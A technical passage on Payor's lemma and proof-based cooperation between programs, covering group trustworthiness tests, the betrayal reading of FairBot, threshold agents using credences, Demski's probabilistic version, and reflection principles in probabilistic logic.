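In Critch's interpretation, each member checks that the group is trustworthy before joining. A group is trustworthy if, whenever it verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. In these terms, Payor's lemma is that if it can be proved that a group cooperates whenever it has verified its own trustworthiness, then the group cooperates.

Critch adds that trustworthiness is a substantive claim, because a formal verifier can have bugs and a group of people can fail to understand itself. This is a good point about people and buggy software, but it doesn't apply to PA. If PA is sound, □E → E is true of every group, including one that contains a DefectBot. A group of cooperators is different because PA can *prove* □E → E from their code, which makes each of them respond to the right kind of proof. Most of the information in the test therefore comes from the outer box.

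In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor draws the practical lesson that members of human groups should look for places where they cannot verify one another or inspect their leaders, and raise the alarm when they find one. A group that cannot establish its own trustworthiness may have to dissolve and reorganise. Payor later wrote on the Alignment Forum that the result informs how he tells high-integrity situations from low-integrity ones, though he had not had much success explaining why.

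### Hope

A commenter on Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* proposes a different word, hope, for the sentence □x → x, because it describes a willingness to bring x about once one believes in it. If x is bad, the same willingness is harmful fatalism. When two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, they have this willingness towards mutual defection, which is why both defect.

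A program could resist a bad x by doing the opposite whenever it finds a proof of x, so that □x → ¬x. The commenter points out that this prevents belief in x but doesn't prevent x from happening.

The commenter reads □(□x → x) for a coalition as coordination around a shared hope. No member can decide alone what the coalition hopes for, and its designers can't hard-code it before they know who will join. So the members first check whether they would act together on a given hope, then judge whether that is reason enough to act.

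The cooperation condition can be compared to an assurance contract, a pledge to fund a project that binds only if enough other people pledge too. Signing one is easier than donating unconditionally. In this comparison, Payor's lemma guarantees that the project gets its money if everyone signs. In Critch's theorem, the signature is a line of code that makes a member cooperate if the group's test succeeds. If the members share a sound theory, they are also protected as signatories expect to be, since none of them cooperates unless all do.

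The condition □x → x resembles an I-will-if-you-will pledge, which is a familiar reason to act. Somebody still has to decide that the pledged project is worth funding, because the condition does not show that x is good.

### Betrayal

The August 2026 essay *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* starts by stating FairBot's rule negatively: a fair player defects exactly when it is possible that the opponent defects, meaning that there is no proof that the opponent cooperates. By Löb's theorem, two such players cooperate, even though it seems that each might defect because the other might. The essay's author could follow the proof but couldn't imagine a player reasoning that way and deciding to cooperate.

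The essay therefore changes which possibility makes a player defect. I *betray* you if I defect even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player defects exactly when it is possible that the opponent betrays them. Suppose you and I are both fair, and you know that I am.

1. Betraying you requires defecting against you. So if you have a proof that I cooperate, you also have a proof that I don't betray you.
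2. Since you are fair, you cooperate in that case. You therefore never defect against someone you know will cooperate, which means that you never betray anyone.
3. The same goes for me, and you can work this out. You know that I won't betray you, so you cooperate.

In symbols, B betrays A if □A ∧ ¬B. A proof that this doesn't happen is a proof of □A → B, so the new rule is the same as the Payor agent's. Showing that the new rule agrees with the old one still requires Löb's theorem.

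A discussion under the essay retells the argument as a story about successive days, replacing "provably" with "on the day before". Suppose you defect today. Then I must have betrayed you yesterday, by defecting although you had cooperated two days ago. But I defected yesterday only because you had betrayed me two days ago, by defecting that day. So you would have both cooperated and defected two days ago, which is impossible.

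The story also shows why suspicion no longer sustains itself. If two players each copy the other's previous move, a feud with no first day can continue indefinitely, because every defection justifies the next. The betrayal rule makes such a feud impossible. If both players defected every day, neither would be defecting against a cooperator, so there would be no betrayals and the rule would require both to cooperate.

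In a comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, Payor describes much the same picture, using Sam Eisenstat's term "discursive time". The programs play only once, but their nested proofs give them a sequence of stages at which they can respond to each other without a physical clock.

I would be safe cooperating with you because you won't betray me. A player could act on this reason, but it doesn't show that cooperating is better than defecting. CooperateBot can't betray anyone either, so a fair player cooperates with it and gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. The essay acknowledges this and distinguishes playing fair from playing to win.

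### Treating the opponent's belief as settled by one's choice

In the discussion, someone suggested thinking of betrayal as the opponent's choice. The reply was that it also depends on the player who would be betrayed, who decides whether the opponent has the opportunity, because there has to be a proof that this player cooperates. Payor's own account of choice relies on that player's control over the opportunity.

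Payor explained it in the comments under Critch's post with two players, Alice and Bob, who have perfect models of each other. Alice studies Bob and finds that his decision depends on what he concludes about her. She could model Bob modelling her, then herself modelling Bob in that model, and so on. Payor thinks she should stop at the first step, because Bob is asking what Alice will do, and she decides that. So she supposes that Bob concludes she will cooperate, and works out how he would respond. If he would cooperate, she cooperates, and her supposition comes true.

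Payor compares this to causal surgery, in which one sets a single variable by hand and traces the effects. Here the variable is Bob's belief about Alice. In the later discussion of Kripke frames, he recalled being "very bothered" by analyses that reached the opponent's check on □A but didn't take the shortcut, even though the agent controls the result of that check.

Alice also avoids the endless loop that two programs enter if each begins by running the other. Critch observes in *Acausal normalcy* that nested arguments don't overflow as nested simulations do, because two agents can each write a self-validating argument about the other without infinite recursion.

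Alice's supposition is justified if, whenever she cooperates, Bob can prove that she does. A Payor agent always meets this condition, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof, and PA can verify that the proof exists. A player who cooperated on a whim could not reason this way.

The Kripke-frame essay raises another worry. Assuming a proof that Alice cooperates seems to put Bob in front of a CooperateBot, and Alice shouldn't care whether Bob would exploit a CooperateBot. Payor replied that Bob still has Alice's full description, and that the assumed proof covers only her behaviour towards him, not towards DefectBot.

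The distinction matters when Alice plays PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot. If Alice had replaced herself with a CooperateBot to predict PrudentBot's move, she would have predicted defection. But PrudentBot also checks what its opponent does to DefectBot, and Alice's real code defects there. The assumed proof of her cooperation meets PrudentBot's other condition. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot cooperates if □A, so Alice cooperates with it.

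### What "if I cooperate" can mean

Alice's reasoning depends on the conditional "if I cooperate, so does Bob". Payor first wrote it as A → B, which he calls a "poor man's counterfactual". The arrow is material implication, so A → B is false only when Alice cooperates and Bob defects. If Alice defects, both A → B and A → ¬B are true whatever Bob does, so neither shows what would have happened if she had cooperated.

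The problem is worst for a program that acts on the mere truth of the conditional, because no program can follow that rule. Let G be the outcome the program wants, such as Bob cooperating, and let X be a mechanism that activates exactly when X → G is true. If X doesn't activate, X → G is true, so X should have activated. If X does activate, G has to be true. When Bob is a DefectBot, G is false, so X can neither activate nor stay inactive without breaking the rule.

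Payor therefore has the mechanism act if and only if X → G is provable, which is written X ↔ □(X → G). The mechanism can now stay idle without contradiction, because X → G can be true without being provable.

The Payor agent also replaces A with □A inside the conditional. This lets it ignore any unverifiable reasons it might have for cooperating. It also describes the game better, because the opponent has to move before it can observe A's action and so can respond only to what it proves about that action. In the thread on Kripke frames, the essay's author defends □A on this ground, and suggests that even in a one-player problem we should treat the environment as containing a copy of the agent that acts on proofs. Payor grants that the inner box spares the designer from showing that the opponent can tell when the mechanism has activated. But he finds this form more brittle, and suspects that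 it is a bit of a hack compared with X ↔ □(X → G), where the condition is about the activation itself.

But □A → B is a material implication, so it is true whenever A's cooperation has no proof. Against DefectBot, PA doesn't prove that A cooperates if PA is consistent, so the sentence "if A provably cooperates, DefectBot cooperates" is true. As a counterfactual it would be absurd, since nothing A does could make DefectBot cooperate. A defects only because PA can't prove the sentence. If PA could prove it, A would find the proof and cooperate, PA would prove that A cooperates, and it would follow that DefectBot cooperates.

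So the box prevents the agent from acting on the vacuous truth, but it doesn't turn the conditional into a counterfactual. Payor admits that the construction works "perhaps just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out". He still trusts the underlying idea of cooperating if choosing to do so leads to a good outcome, and would like a better mathematical treatment of it.

To prefer cooperation to defection, Alice would also want to know that Bob defects if she does. The corresponding sentence is □¬A → ¬B, but the failed attempts to build a prudent agent from it showed that it carries no information about Bob once Alice provably cooperates.

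### From a rule for one game to a decision procedure

Demski's post compares how someone who wants a good outcome x could use the two theorems. He calls □x belief in x, □x → x the reliability of that belief, and □(□x → x) trust. Someone using Löb's theorem would arrange things so that *belief* in x makes x real, while someone using Payor's lemma would arrange things so that *trust* does.

The Löb version extends to a general procedure in which the agent searches for what it can prove would follow from each available action, then takes the action with the best consequence it has found. Demski concedes that describing this in terms of Löb's theorem is a "weird and spooky" way to present the familiar idea of looking for actions with good results.

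Critch's rule, by contrast, is a fixed strategy for a known game. The designer has decided which output counts as cooperation and put E into the test. The payoffs appear nowhere in the code, so if we changed them to give each player 2 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation, Critch's agents would still cooperate, and each would get 1.

A general procedure would have to choose x itself, which is hard when several outcomes are worth having. Payor suggests giving each possible reason for acting its own self-referential mechanism and trying the mechanisms in sequence, but says he hasn't worked out what the resulting agent would look like. We can see one difficulty by trying Critch's test in sequence. Suppose two programs have to agree on one of two file formats. Either is better than no agreement, but the designers prefer different ones. Let F be "both choose the first format" and S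 be "both choose the second".

- Program 1 chooses the first format if PA proves □F → F. Otherwise it chooses the second if PA proves □S → S.
- Program 2 runs the same tests in the opposite order.
- A program that finds neither proof chooses no format.

Suppose PA proved F. Program 2 chooses the first format only if its earlier search, for a proof of □S → S, has failed. PA would then also prove that this search fails, but a consistent PA can't prove that any sentence lacks a proof. So PA doesn't prove F, and for the same reason it doesn't prove S. By Löb's theorem, all the searches fail, and the programs choose no format. If both programs had tested F first, they would have chosen the first format, by Payor's lemma. The designers have to agree on the order beforehand, which is the kind of negotiation the commenter on Demski's post had in mind.

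The Kripke-frame essay proposes dividing an agent into a "quant" and a "manager". The quant would give the manager a *complete report*, which states the consequence of every available action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manager would cooperate if the report is that the opponent does whatever the agent does, and defect otherwise. If the quant searches through proofs in an unknown order and hands over the first report it finds, we can predict the manager's action only by assuming that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove every report. How to express "this action has this consequence" inside the reports remains an open question.

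Critch's agents also start with a list of the other players and their proof systems. Demski doesn't see how a general procedure could reproduce their strategy without being given this data. He finds that unnatural, since a real agent would have to discover which other agents exist. His attempt to turn Payor's lemma into a procedure leaves out this data, and he isn't sure he has found the right analogy. For provability, the resulting procedure is closely related to the Löb version, because Löb's theorem makes trust equivalent to belief. That equivalence fails when credences replace proofs, and Demski did not yet know what procedure Payor's lemma would lead to in that case.

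## Agents that cooperate when belief passes a threshold

FairBot and its relatives cooperate only if they find a proof, whereas a *threshold agent* acts when its credence in a stated sentence, the probability it assigns to that sentence, is above a fixed number. Let P(x) be the credence in x, and let □_c x now mean P(x) > c, where c lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) explains this kind of box in terms of betting. An agent whose credence in x is above 0.9 expects to profit from staking 9 dollars on a bet that pays out 10 dollars if x is true.

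The simplest threshold agent puts such a test in place of FairBot's proof search:

```
def ThresholdBot(opponent):
    if P("opponent(ThresholdBot) = C") > 0.9:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Two of these agents playing each other satisfy A ↔ □_c B and B ↔ □_c A, with c = 0.9. If each has credence 1 that the other cooperates, both tests succeed and both programs cooperate, so both credences are accurate. If each has credence 0, both tests fail and both programs defect, so the credences are again accurate. The definitions of two FairBots also seem to allow both outcomes, but Löb's theorem excludes mutual defection in that case, whereas nothing excludes either outcome here.

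A commenter under Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* suggests reading □x as "probably x", perhaps according to a prediction market. If two players cooperate when the market probability of mutual cooperation is above 90% and defect otherwise, prices of 1 and 0 are both self-fulfilling.

More careful reasoning about the sentences wouldn't settle the matter. *Logical inductors in multistable situations* considers sentences whose truth depends on the probability a logical inductor assigns them. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and refines them so that no computationally limited trader can make unlimited profits by betting against it. If a sentence is true whenever its probability is above one half, the probability could settle at 0, 1 or one half, though at one half the smallest fluctuation changes the outcome. None of these gives a trader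 a guaranteed profit. According to the reply there, the definition of a logical inductor doesn't require any particular answer, and the published algorithm's answer depends on an adjustable weighting of Turing machines. Whether two simple threshold agents cooperate could therefore depend on this weighting, even if neither designer considered it.

### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

The two simple threshold agents satisfy the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. If the credence in A ∧ B is above c, so are the credences in A and in B, and both programs cooperate. This gives ⊢ □_c(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), where ⊢ now means provability in a theory that extends PA and can express claims about credences. If □_c were a provability operator, Löb's theorem would then give ⊢ A ∧ B.

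The usual proof fails because distributivity is weaker. In a three-horse race, an example van Eijck and Renne also use, let horses 1, 2 and 3 have chances of winning of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Let x be "horse 1 loses" and y be "horse 2 wins".

- The credence in x is 0.9.
- The credence in x → y is also 0.9, since this conditional is false only if horse 3 wins.
- The credence in y is 0.8.

An agent can therefore be 90% confident of a conditional and of its first half, but only 80% confident of its second half. Since x → y is true when y is true or x is false, P(x → y) ≤ P(y) + 1 − P(x). If P(x) and P(x → y) are both above c, this guarantees only that P(y) is above 2c − 1, as Demski calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. Van Eijck and Renne show that changing the threshold doesn't help. For any c strictly between 0 and 1, if horse 2 wins with probability exactly c and the other two horses share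 the rest equally, the credences in x and x → y are above c but the credence in y isn't.

In the proof of Löb's theorem, credence drops at the step from □(□L → x) and □□L to □x. Credences above 0.9 in □L → x and □L guarantee only a credence above 0.8 in x, but applying the hypothesis □_0.9 x → x requires a credence above 0.9 in x.

A better choice of thresholds makes up for this loss. The hypothesis is still ⊢ □_0.9 x → x, but L is now equivalent to □_0.95 L → x. Suppose P(L) is above 0.95. Then P(□_0.95 L → x) is too, because L implies that sentence. If P(□_0.95 L) is also above 0.95, then P(x) is above 0.9, and x follows by the hypothesis. The rest of Löb's proof then goes through. But the assumption that P(□_0.95 L) is also above 0.95 requires internal necessitation for credences, the principle that an agent with a credence above 0.95 in L is also more than 95% confident that its credence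 is that high. So Löb's theorem would hold for credences if internal necessitation did.

A counterexample shows that it can't. Suppose the theory proves that the false sentence ⊥ has probability 0. Then ⊢ ¬□_c ⊥, and therefore ⊢ □_c ⊥ → ⊥, because the first half of the conditional is false. Löb's theorem would then give ⊢ ⊥. PA avoids this contradiction because it can't prove ¬□⊥, but a theory of credences can easily prove that 0 = 1 has probability 0. A consistent theory that proves this and the ordinary laws of probability therefore can't have internal necessitation. Van Eijck and Renne's agents are always certain of what they believe, but this doesn't lead to a contradiction because their language can't express self-referential sentences like L.

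Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the more general point that you can think your belief about x is very probably accurate while giving x a low probability. Let x be "this lottery ticket wins", with a credence of 0.001. You know your credence isn't above 0.9, so you know □_0.9 x is false and can be certain of □_0.9 x → x. If the GL form of Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) → □x, held for credences, you would have to be more than 90% confident of winning.

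So trust and belief, in Demski's terms, are no longer the same, and a threshold agent can pass a test for one but fail the same test for the other.

### Demski's two rules

Payor's proof uses neither internal necessitation nor full distributivity, so neither failure affects it. Demski proposed a version of the lemma for credences in March 2023. The theory needs a symbol for P and enough arithmetic to compare rational numbers, and it has to obey two rules:

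- If ⊢ x, then ⊢ P(x) = 1.
- If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ P(x) ≤ P(y).

Under the first rule, if a sentence is provable, then it is also provable that the sentence has probability 1. Under the second, if one sentence provably implies another, then the implied sentence is provably at least as probable. In the horse race, "horse 1 wins" implies "horse 1 or horse 3 wins", so the credence in "horse 1 or horse 3 wins" is at least as high.

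The two properties that Payor's proof requires of the box follow directly.

- **Necessitation.** Suppose ⊢ x. By the first rule, ⊢ P(x) = 1. Since c is below 1, ⊢ P(x) > c, which is ⊢ □_c x.
- **Weak distributivity.** Suppose ⊢ x → y. By the second rule, ⊢ P(x) ≤ P(y). If P(x) is above c, then so is P(y), and the theory can prove this. Hence ⊢ □_c x → □_c y.

The conclusions of both rules begin with ⊢, so the theory has to prove that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability. It isn't enough that they happen to do so. Demski describes this as self-knowledge about the rules the credences follow, rather than about their exact values. He wasn't satisfied that the two rules are reasonable for a theory that reasons about its own credences. Whether they can be consistent with sensible credences is a separate question.

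### The lemma for credences

For any sentence x and any c strictly between 0 and 1, if ⊢ □_c(□_c x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

1. ⊢ x → (□_c x → x). This is a tautology.
2. ⊢ □_c x → □_c(□_c x → x), from line 1. **Weak distributivity is enough for this step.**
3. ⊢ □_c(□_c x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □_c x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □_c(□_c x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

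Line 2 is the only step where credence in one sentence has to carry over to another. No credence is lost, because line 1 is a theorem rather than something the agent merely believes with credence 0.9. The sentence □_c x → x is weaker than x, so its probability is at least as high. For example, if P(x) is 0.93, then P(□_c x → x) is at least 0.93.

The new test excludes mutual defection. Let E be the statement that two programs both cooperate, and suppose each cooperates if □_c(□_c E → E). Suppose also that their credence in E is 0 and that they are certain of this. Then they are certain that □_c E is false, so they are certain of the conditional □_c E → E. Both tests succeed and both programs cooperate, so the credence of 0 is inaccurate, whereas it was accurate for two simple threshold agents.

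The sentence ⊥, which refutes Löb's theorem for □_c, is not a counterexample to Payor's lemma. Since ⊢ □_c ⊥ → ⊥, necessitation gives ⊢ □_c(□_c ⊥ → ⊥). Payor's hypothesis for ⊥ is ⊢ □_c(□_c ⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which a consistent theory can't satisfy because it would then prove ⊥. So ⊥ satisfies Löb's hypothesis but not Payor's, although the two hypotheses are equivalent for provability in PA.

*Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* (2024) classifies a high-probability box as monotonic but non-normal, so Kumar's earlier remark that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic doesn't cover it. The box is monotonic because it preserves provable implications, and non-normal because full distributivity fails. Kripke models don't suit such a box, since any box defined by arrows between worlds satisfies full distributivity.

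*Neighbourhood models* give each world a list of sets of worlds in place of arrows. □_c x is true at a world if the set of worlds where x is true is on that world's list. For credences, a set is on the list if its probability is above c. The set of all worlds is then on every list, and if a set is on a list, so are its supersets.

The lemma has a short proof in these models too. Suppose the hypothesis □_c(□_c x → x) → x is true at every world but x is false at a world u.

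1. □_c(□_c x → x) must be false at u. The set of all worlds is on u's list, so □_c x → x can't be true everywhere. At some world v, then, □_c x is true and x is false.
2. Every world where x is true is also a world where □_c x → x is true. Since the first set is on v's list, so is the second, which means that □_c(□_c x → x) is true at v.
3. By the hypothesis, x is true at v, which contradicts step 1.

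As in the Kripke version, two worlds are enough, but the second can be anywhere in the model, since no arrows connect it to the first.

### A group with different thresholds

In November 2023, Kumar applied the lemma to a group whose members demand different levels of confidence. Suppose A's threshold is 0.6, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.9, and all three use the same credence function P. Let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. Each agent tests the same conditional, which contains the highest of the three thresholds:

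1. ⊢ □_0.6(□_0.9 E → E) → A
2. ⊢ □_0.8(□_0.9 E → E) → B
3. ⊢ □_0.9(□_0.9 E → E) → C
4. ⊢ □_0.9(□_0.9 E → E) → E, from lines 1 to 3. A credence above 0.9 is also above 0.6 and 0.8, so if C's test succeeds, so do the other two.
5. ⊢ E, by the lemma with c = 0.9.

Both boxes in line 4 use the highest threshold. The outer box needs it so that every agent's threshold is met. A credence of 0.85 in the conditional would be enough for A and B, but not for C. The proof then requires the inner box's threshold to be at least as high as the outer one's.

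To see why, suppose the agents tested □_0.6 E → E instead. Lines 1 to 4 of the lemma's proof would then show only that a credence above 0.9 in E guarantees E. This is weaker than the conditional the agents test, which requires a credence above 0.6 to be enough, so the proof could not continue.

Apart from the problem with the proof, Demski's two rules allow cooperation to fail. Suppose the agents' credence in E is 0.7 and they are certain that it is above 0.6. Then their credence in □_0.6 E → E is also 0.7, so A cooperates but B and C defect. If the inner box's threshold is 0.9 instead, agents who are certain that their credence in E is only 0.7 are also certain that □_0.9 E is false. They therefore have credence 1 in the conditional, and all three cooperate.

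An inner threshold of 0.95 would also work. A credence above 0.95 in E also gives a credence above 0.9 in the conditional, so everyone cooperates, and this proves □_0.95 E → E. The designers could therefore agree on a high inner threshold in advance without revealing their own thresholds, as long as none of their own exceeds it.

The theorem requires no evidence beyond the agents' code. Since E is provable, its probability is 1 by Demski's first rule, and so is the probability of the conditional that the agents test. Raising C's threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 would therefore not change the outcome. Kumar describes the result as cooperation that occurs when the evidence for it exceeds every member's threshold, which wrongly suggests that evidence has to accumulate until it satisfies the most cautious member. He later added a note that the post's framing is somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken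 literally, though he stands by some of its core intuitions.

The theorem doesn't show that these agents are safe against a defector, and their test can succeed when their credence in E is low.

### Separate beliefs

Kumar gives each agent its own credence function (P_A, P_B and P_C) but labels the boxes in his proof only with thresholds. With separate functions, the fourth line of the group proof no longer follows. If C's credence in the conditional is 0.95, B's might still be 0.5, so it does not matter that 0.95 is above B's threshold.

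We can repair this by using a group box like the one in Critch's theorem. Let □_A x mean P_A(x) > 0.6, let □_B x mean P_B(x) > 0.8, and let □_C x mean P_C(x) > 0.9. Let □_E x be the conjunction of all three, so that □_E x means that each agent's credence in x is above its own threshold. A's program is then

```
def A(others):
    if P_A("if P_A(E) > 0.6, P_B(E) > 0.8 and P_C(E) > 0.9, then E") > 0.6:
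        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

B and C test the same sentence with their own credence functions and thresholds.

1. ⊢ □_A(□_E E → E) → A, and likewise for B and C.
2. ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E, by combining the three conditions.
3. ⊢ E, by Payor's lemma with □_E as the box.

Line 3 requires □_E to have the same two properties as before. If x is provable, all three agents provably have credence 1 in it, so ⊢ □_E x. If x → y is provable, each agent's credence in y is provably at least as high as its credence in x, so ⊢ □_E x → □_E y.

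The agents no longer need a single highest threshold, because the group box compares each agent's credence with that agent's own threshold. They can also disagree about any sentence that the theory doesn't settle. A might give horse 1 a chance of 0.1 while B gives it 0.7, and the theorem still applies. However, the common theory has to prove that all three credence functions obey Demski's rules. Each agent must therefore be able to tell from another's code how its credences are organised, even if it can't tell what they are.

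### Agents that do not always follow through

So far, an agent whose test succeeds always cooperates. A commenter under Kumar's post asked what happens if it only probably cooperates, for example because it might lose its connection before sending its move, or because it chooses its move partly at random. E is then no longer provable, and the agents in Critch's theorem would all defect if they share a sound theory.

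The commenter's solution is to have the agents test a claim about the *probability* of mutual cooperation. Suppose, for simplicity, that the three agents share a credence function, that each has a test threshold of 0.8, and that each cooperates with probability above 0.9 after a successful test. Let M be □_0.7 E, the sentence "the credence that everyone cooperates is above 0.7".

1. ⊢ □_0.8(□_0.8 M → M) → □_0.9 A, and likewise for B and C.
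2. ⊢ (□_0.9 A ∧ □_0.9 B ∧ □_0.9 C) → M. Each agent fails to cooperate with probability below 0.1, so the probability that at least one fails is below 0.3.
3. ⊢ □_0.8(□_0.8 M → M) → M, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ M, by the lemma with M as x.

Line 2 needs more than Demski's two rules. It follows if we also assume that P(x) + P(y) = P(x ∧ y) + P(x ∨ y), which Demski lists as a natural further axiom. Since P(x ∨ y) can't exceed 1, if A and B each have probability 0.9, then A ∧ B has probability at least 0.8. Adding C, also with probability 0.9, lowers this bound to 0.7. The same loss weakened distributivity, but it matters less here because M already allows for it, so the lemma can use M without further loss.

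The figure of 0.7 is for the worst case, in which no two agents ever fail together. The probability that all three cooperate is 0.9³, or about 0.73, if the failures are independent, and 0.9 if they always coincide. The table shows how the guarantee changes with group size.

| Members | Each cooperates with probability 0.9: guaranteed | If failures are independent | Each cooperates with probability 0.99: guaranteed | If failures are independent |
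|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In a group of three, some positive guarantee is possible whenever each member follows through with probability above two thirds. The commenter concedes that the guarantee may be quite small but finds it surprising that such agents cooperate at all.

The chance that *everyone* cooperates can also understate how much the players gain. In the three-player game used earlier, players who each cooperate with probability 0.9 get 3.7 each on average, close to the 4 they would get if they always cooperated.

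These calculations assume that the probabilities are right. Demski replied to the commenter that proving M is very different from proving E. If a sound theory proves E, everyone cooperates, but if it proves M, the credence that everyone cooperates is above 0.7, which is evidence about their actions only to the extent that the credences are accurate.

For example, suppose a late change to the communication software makes it send D regardless of what the three programs return. If the credence function doesn't account for this change, it can still assign each agent a 95% chance of cooperating. M is then true, because it is a statement about credences, but all three players defect and get 1 each.

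## Whether threshold agents are consistent and safe from exploitation

Payor's lemma for credences needs a theory that proves two things about the credence function P: every provable sentence has probability 1, and a sentence is never less probable than one that provably implies it. If no function obeyed both rules, the theory would be inconsistent and would prove that every group cooperates, even a group of DefectBots.

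One function obviously obeys them. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* notes that we can give every sentence probability 1. But an agent with these credences is certain that 0 = 1, and it passes every threshold test against every opponent. Demski therefore considers two further axioms that make P look like a probability:

- If ⊢ ¬x, then ⊢ P(x) = 0.
- ⊢ P(x) + P(y) = P(x ∧ y) + P(x ∨ y).

He left open whether all four are consistent together. He worried because the theory describes credences about its own sentences, which is enough self-reference to build a liar sentence.

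### The probabilistic liar and the reflection principle

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", or λ ↔ P(λ) < 0.3 in symbols. If you know your own credences exactly, no credence in λ is stable. At 29% you can see that λ is true, so you should be certain of it, and at 30% you can see that it is false, so you should give it probability 0.

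Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They start with a *coherent* function P, which means one that obeys the usual laws of probability and could have come from assigning weights to the possible ways of settling every sentence. Their *reflection principle* then says that for all rational numbers a and b,

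if a < P(x) < b, then P(a < P(x) < b) = 1.

The first P(x) is the agent's actual credence, and the second is part of a sentence about that credence. An agent whose credence in x is 0.7 must be certain that this credence lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.7. It doesn't have to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

This small amount of uncertainty is enough to avoid a contradiction from λ. If P(λ) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of λ, which would make P(λ) equal to 1. If P(λ) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that λ is false, which would make P(λ) equal to 0. So P(λ) is exactly 0.3, where the principle doesn't require the agent to know which side of 0.3 it is on. Yudkowsky's version of the agent assigns about a 30% chance to its credence being slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being slightly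 over.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that such functions exist. The proof maps each coherent function Q to the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true interval statement about Q. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some function belongs to its own set. The proof doesn't give a way to compute one.

### Kumar's argument and Demski's objection

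Kumar argued that this logic obeys the two rules, so that the lemma holds in a system already known to be consistent. His argument uses a bridge between probability and proof, that P(x) = 1 exactly when ⊢ x. Necessitation then takes three steps:

1. Suppose ⊢ x. Then P(x) = 1.
2. By the reflection principle, P(□_c x) = 1.
3. By the bridge, ⊢ □_c x.

Demski replied in the comments that the bridge is false. Take the sentence L with L ↔ P(L) < 1. If P(L) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that and so certain of L, which is a contradiction. So P(L) = 1, which makes L false. The theory doesn't prove L, so a sentence can have probability 1 without being provable, and step 3 fails. In a later note, Kumar said his post shouldn't be taken literally, but he didn't say there whether Demski's objection was the reason.

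The failure also affects simple sentences, not just odd ones like L. In Christiano's setting the underlying theory has no axioms about P, so it can't even prove P(0 = 0) > 0.9. We could try adding every true interval statement about P as an axiom. This restores necessitation, because if the enlarged theory proves x, then P(x) = 1, so "P(x) is above c" is one of the new axioms.

But weak distributivity still fails. Kumar's argument for it treats the case where P(x) is at most c as trivial, because □_c x is then false. When P(x) is exactly c, however, the reflection principle doesn't make the agent certain that □_c x is false. Let λ now be the liar sentence with threshold c, so that P(λ) = c. The sentence ¬¬λ also has probability exactly c. The enlarged theory proves that both values are within any given distance of c, but it doesn't prove which side of c either one is on, and no axiom connects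 the two. It therefore can't prove □_c λ → □_c ¬¬λ, although λ → ¬¬λ is a tautology. Choosing a different threshold doesn't help, because every rational threshold has its own liar sentence.

The theory lacks a proof that P follows the laws of probability. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states without proof that a function satisfying the reflection principle can also assign probability 1 to its own coherence. Such a function must then assign probability 0 to a general statement of the reflection principle in its own language, even though it satisfies the principle. Even if P did assign probability 1 to its own coherence, that would only be a fact about P's values, and the lemma requires a theorem.

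The theorem doesn't automatically follow from P being definable. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs a function that satisfies the reflection principle for its own definition, but does so by ensuring that the underlying theory can't rule out any finite list of values for the function, including P(0 = 0) = 0. The post leaves open whether a definable function of this kind can exist over a theory that proves useful facts about it.

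### Functions that do obey the rules

The lemma doesn't use the reflection principle, so we can drop that principle and look for a function that satisfies the two rules. Let P(x) be 1 if PA proves x and 0 otherwise. If ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x, so ⊢ P(x) = 1. If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ □x → □y, so ⊢ P(x) ≤ P(y). Both rules hold, and □_c x means the same as □x for every c. The threshold agents are then Critch's agents with PA as their shared theory.

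This P isn't a probability function, though. If PA is consistent, it proves neither Gödel's sentence G nor ¬G, so P(G) + P(¬G) = 0, but for a probability function the sum must be 1.

We can correct this by settling every sentence. We go through the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, adding each to PA if it is consistent with what is already there and adding its negation otherwise. The result is a *completion* of PA, which contains exactly one of x and ¬x for every x. Let P be 1 for the sentences in the completion and 0 for the rest. This function is definable in arithmetic. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits Hilbert and Bernays with the related theorem that every consistent theory with a mechanically specified list of axioms has a model definable in arithmetic.

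This P has to obey the laws of probability, and the theory has to prove that it does. But PA can't prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the procedure would reject every sentence it came to. Solomon Feferman's *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960) gives a way around this. For each number n, PA can prove that its first n axioms are consistent. Let PA* be the list of PA's axioms, cut off just before the first one that would make the list inconsistent. Then PA proves that PA* is consistent, because any contradiction would come from finitely many axioms before the cut. If PA is consistent, there is no cut and PA* has the same axioms as PA, though PA can't prove this.

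Now let P come from the completion of PA* instead of PA.

1. Suppose ⊢ x. The proof uses only the first n axioms for some n. PA proves that these are consistent, so it proves that they belong to PA* and that x is in the completion. Hence ⊢ P(x) = 1.
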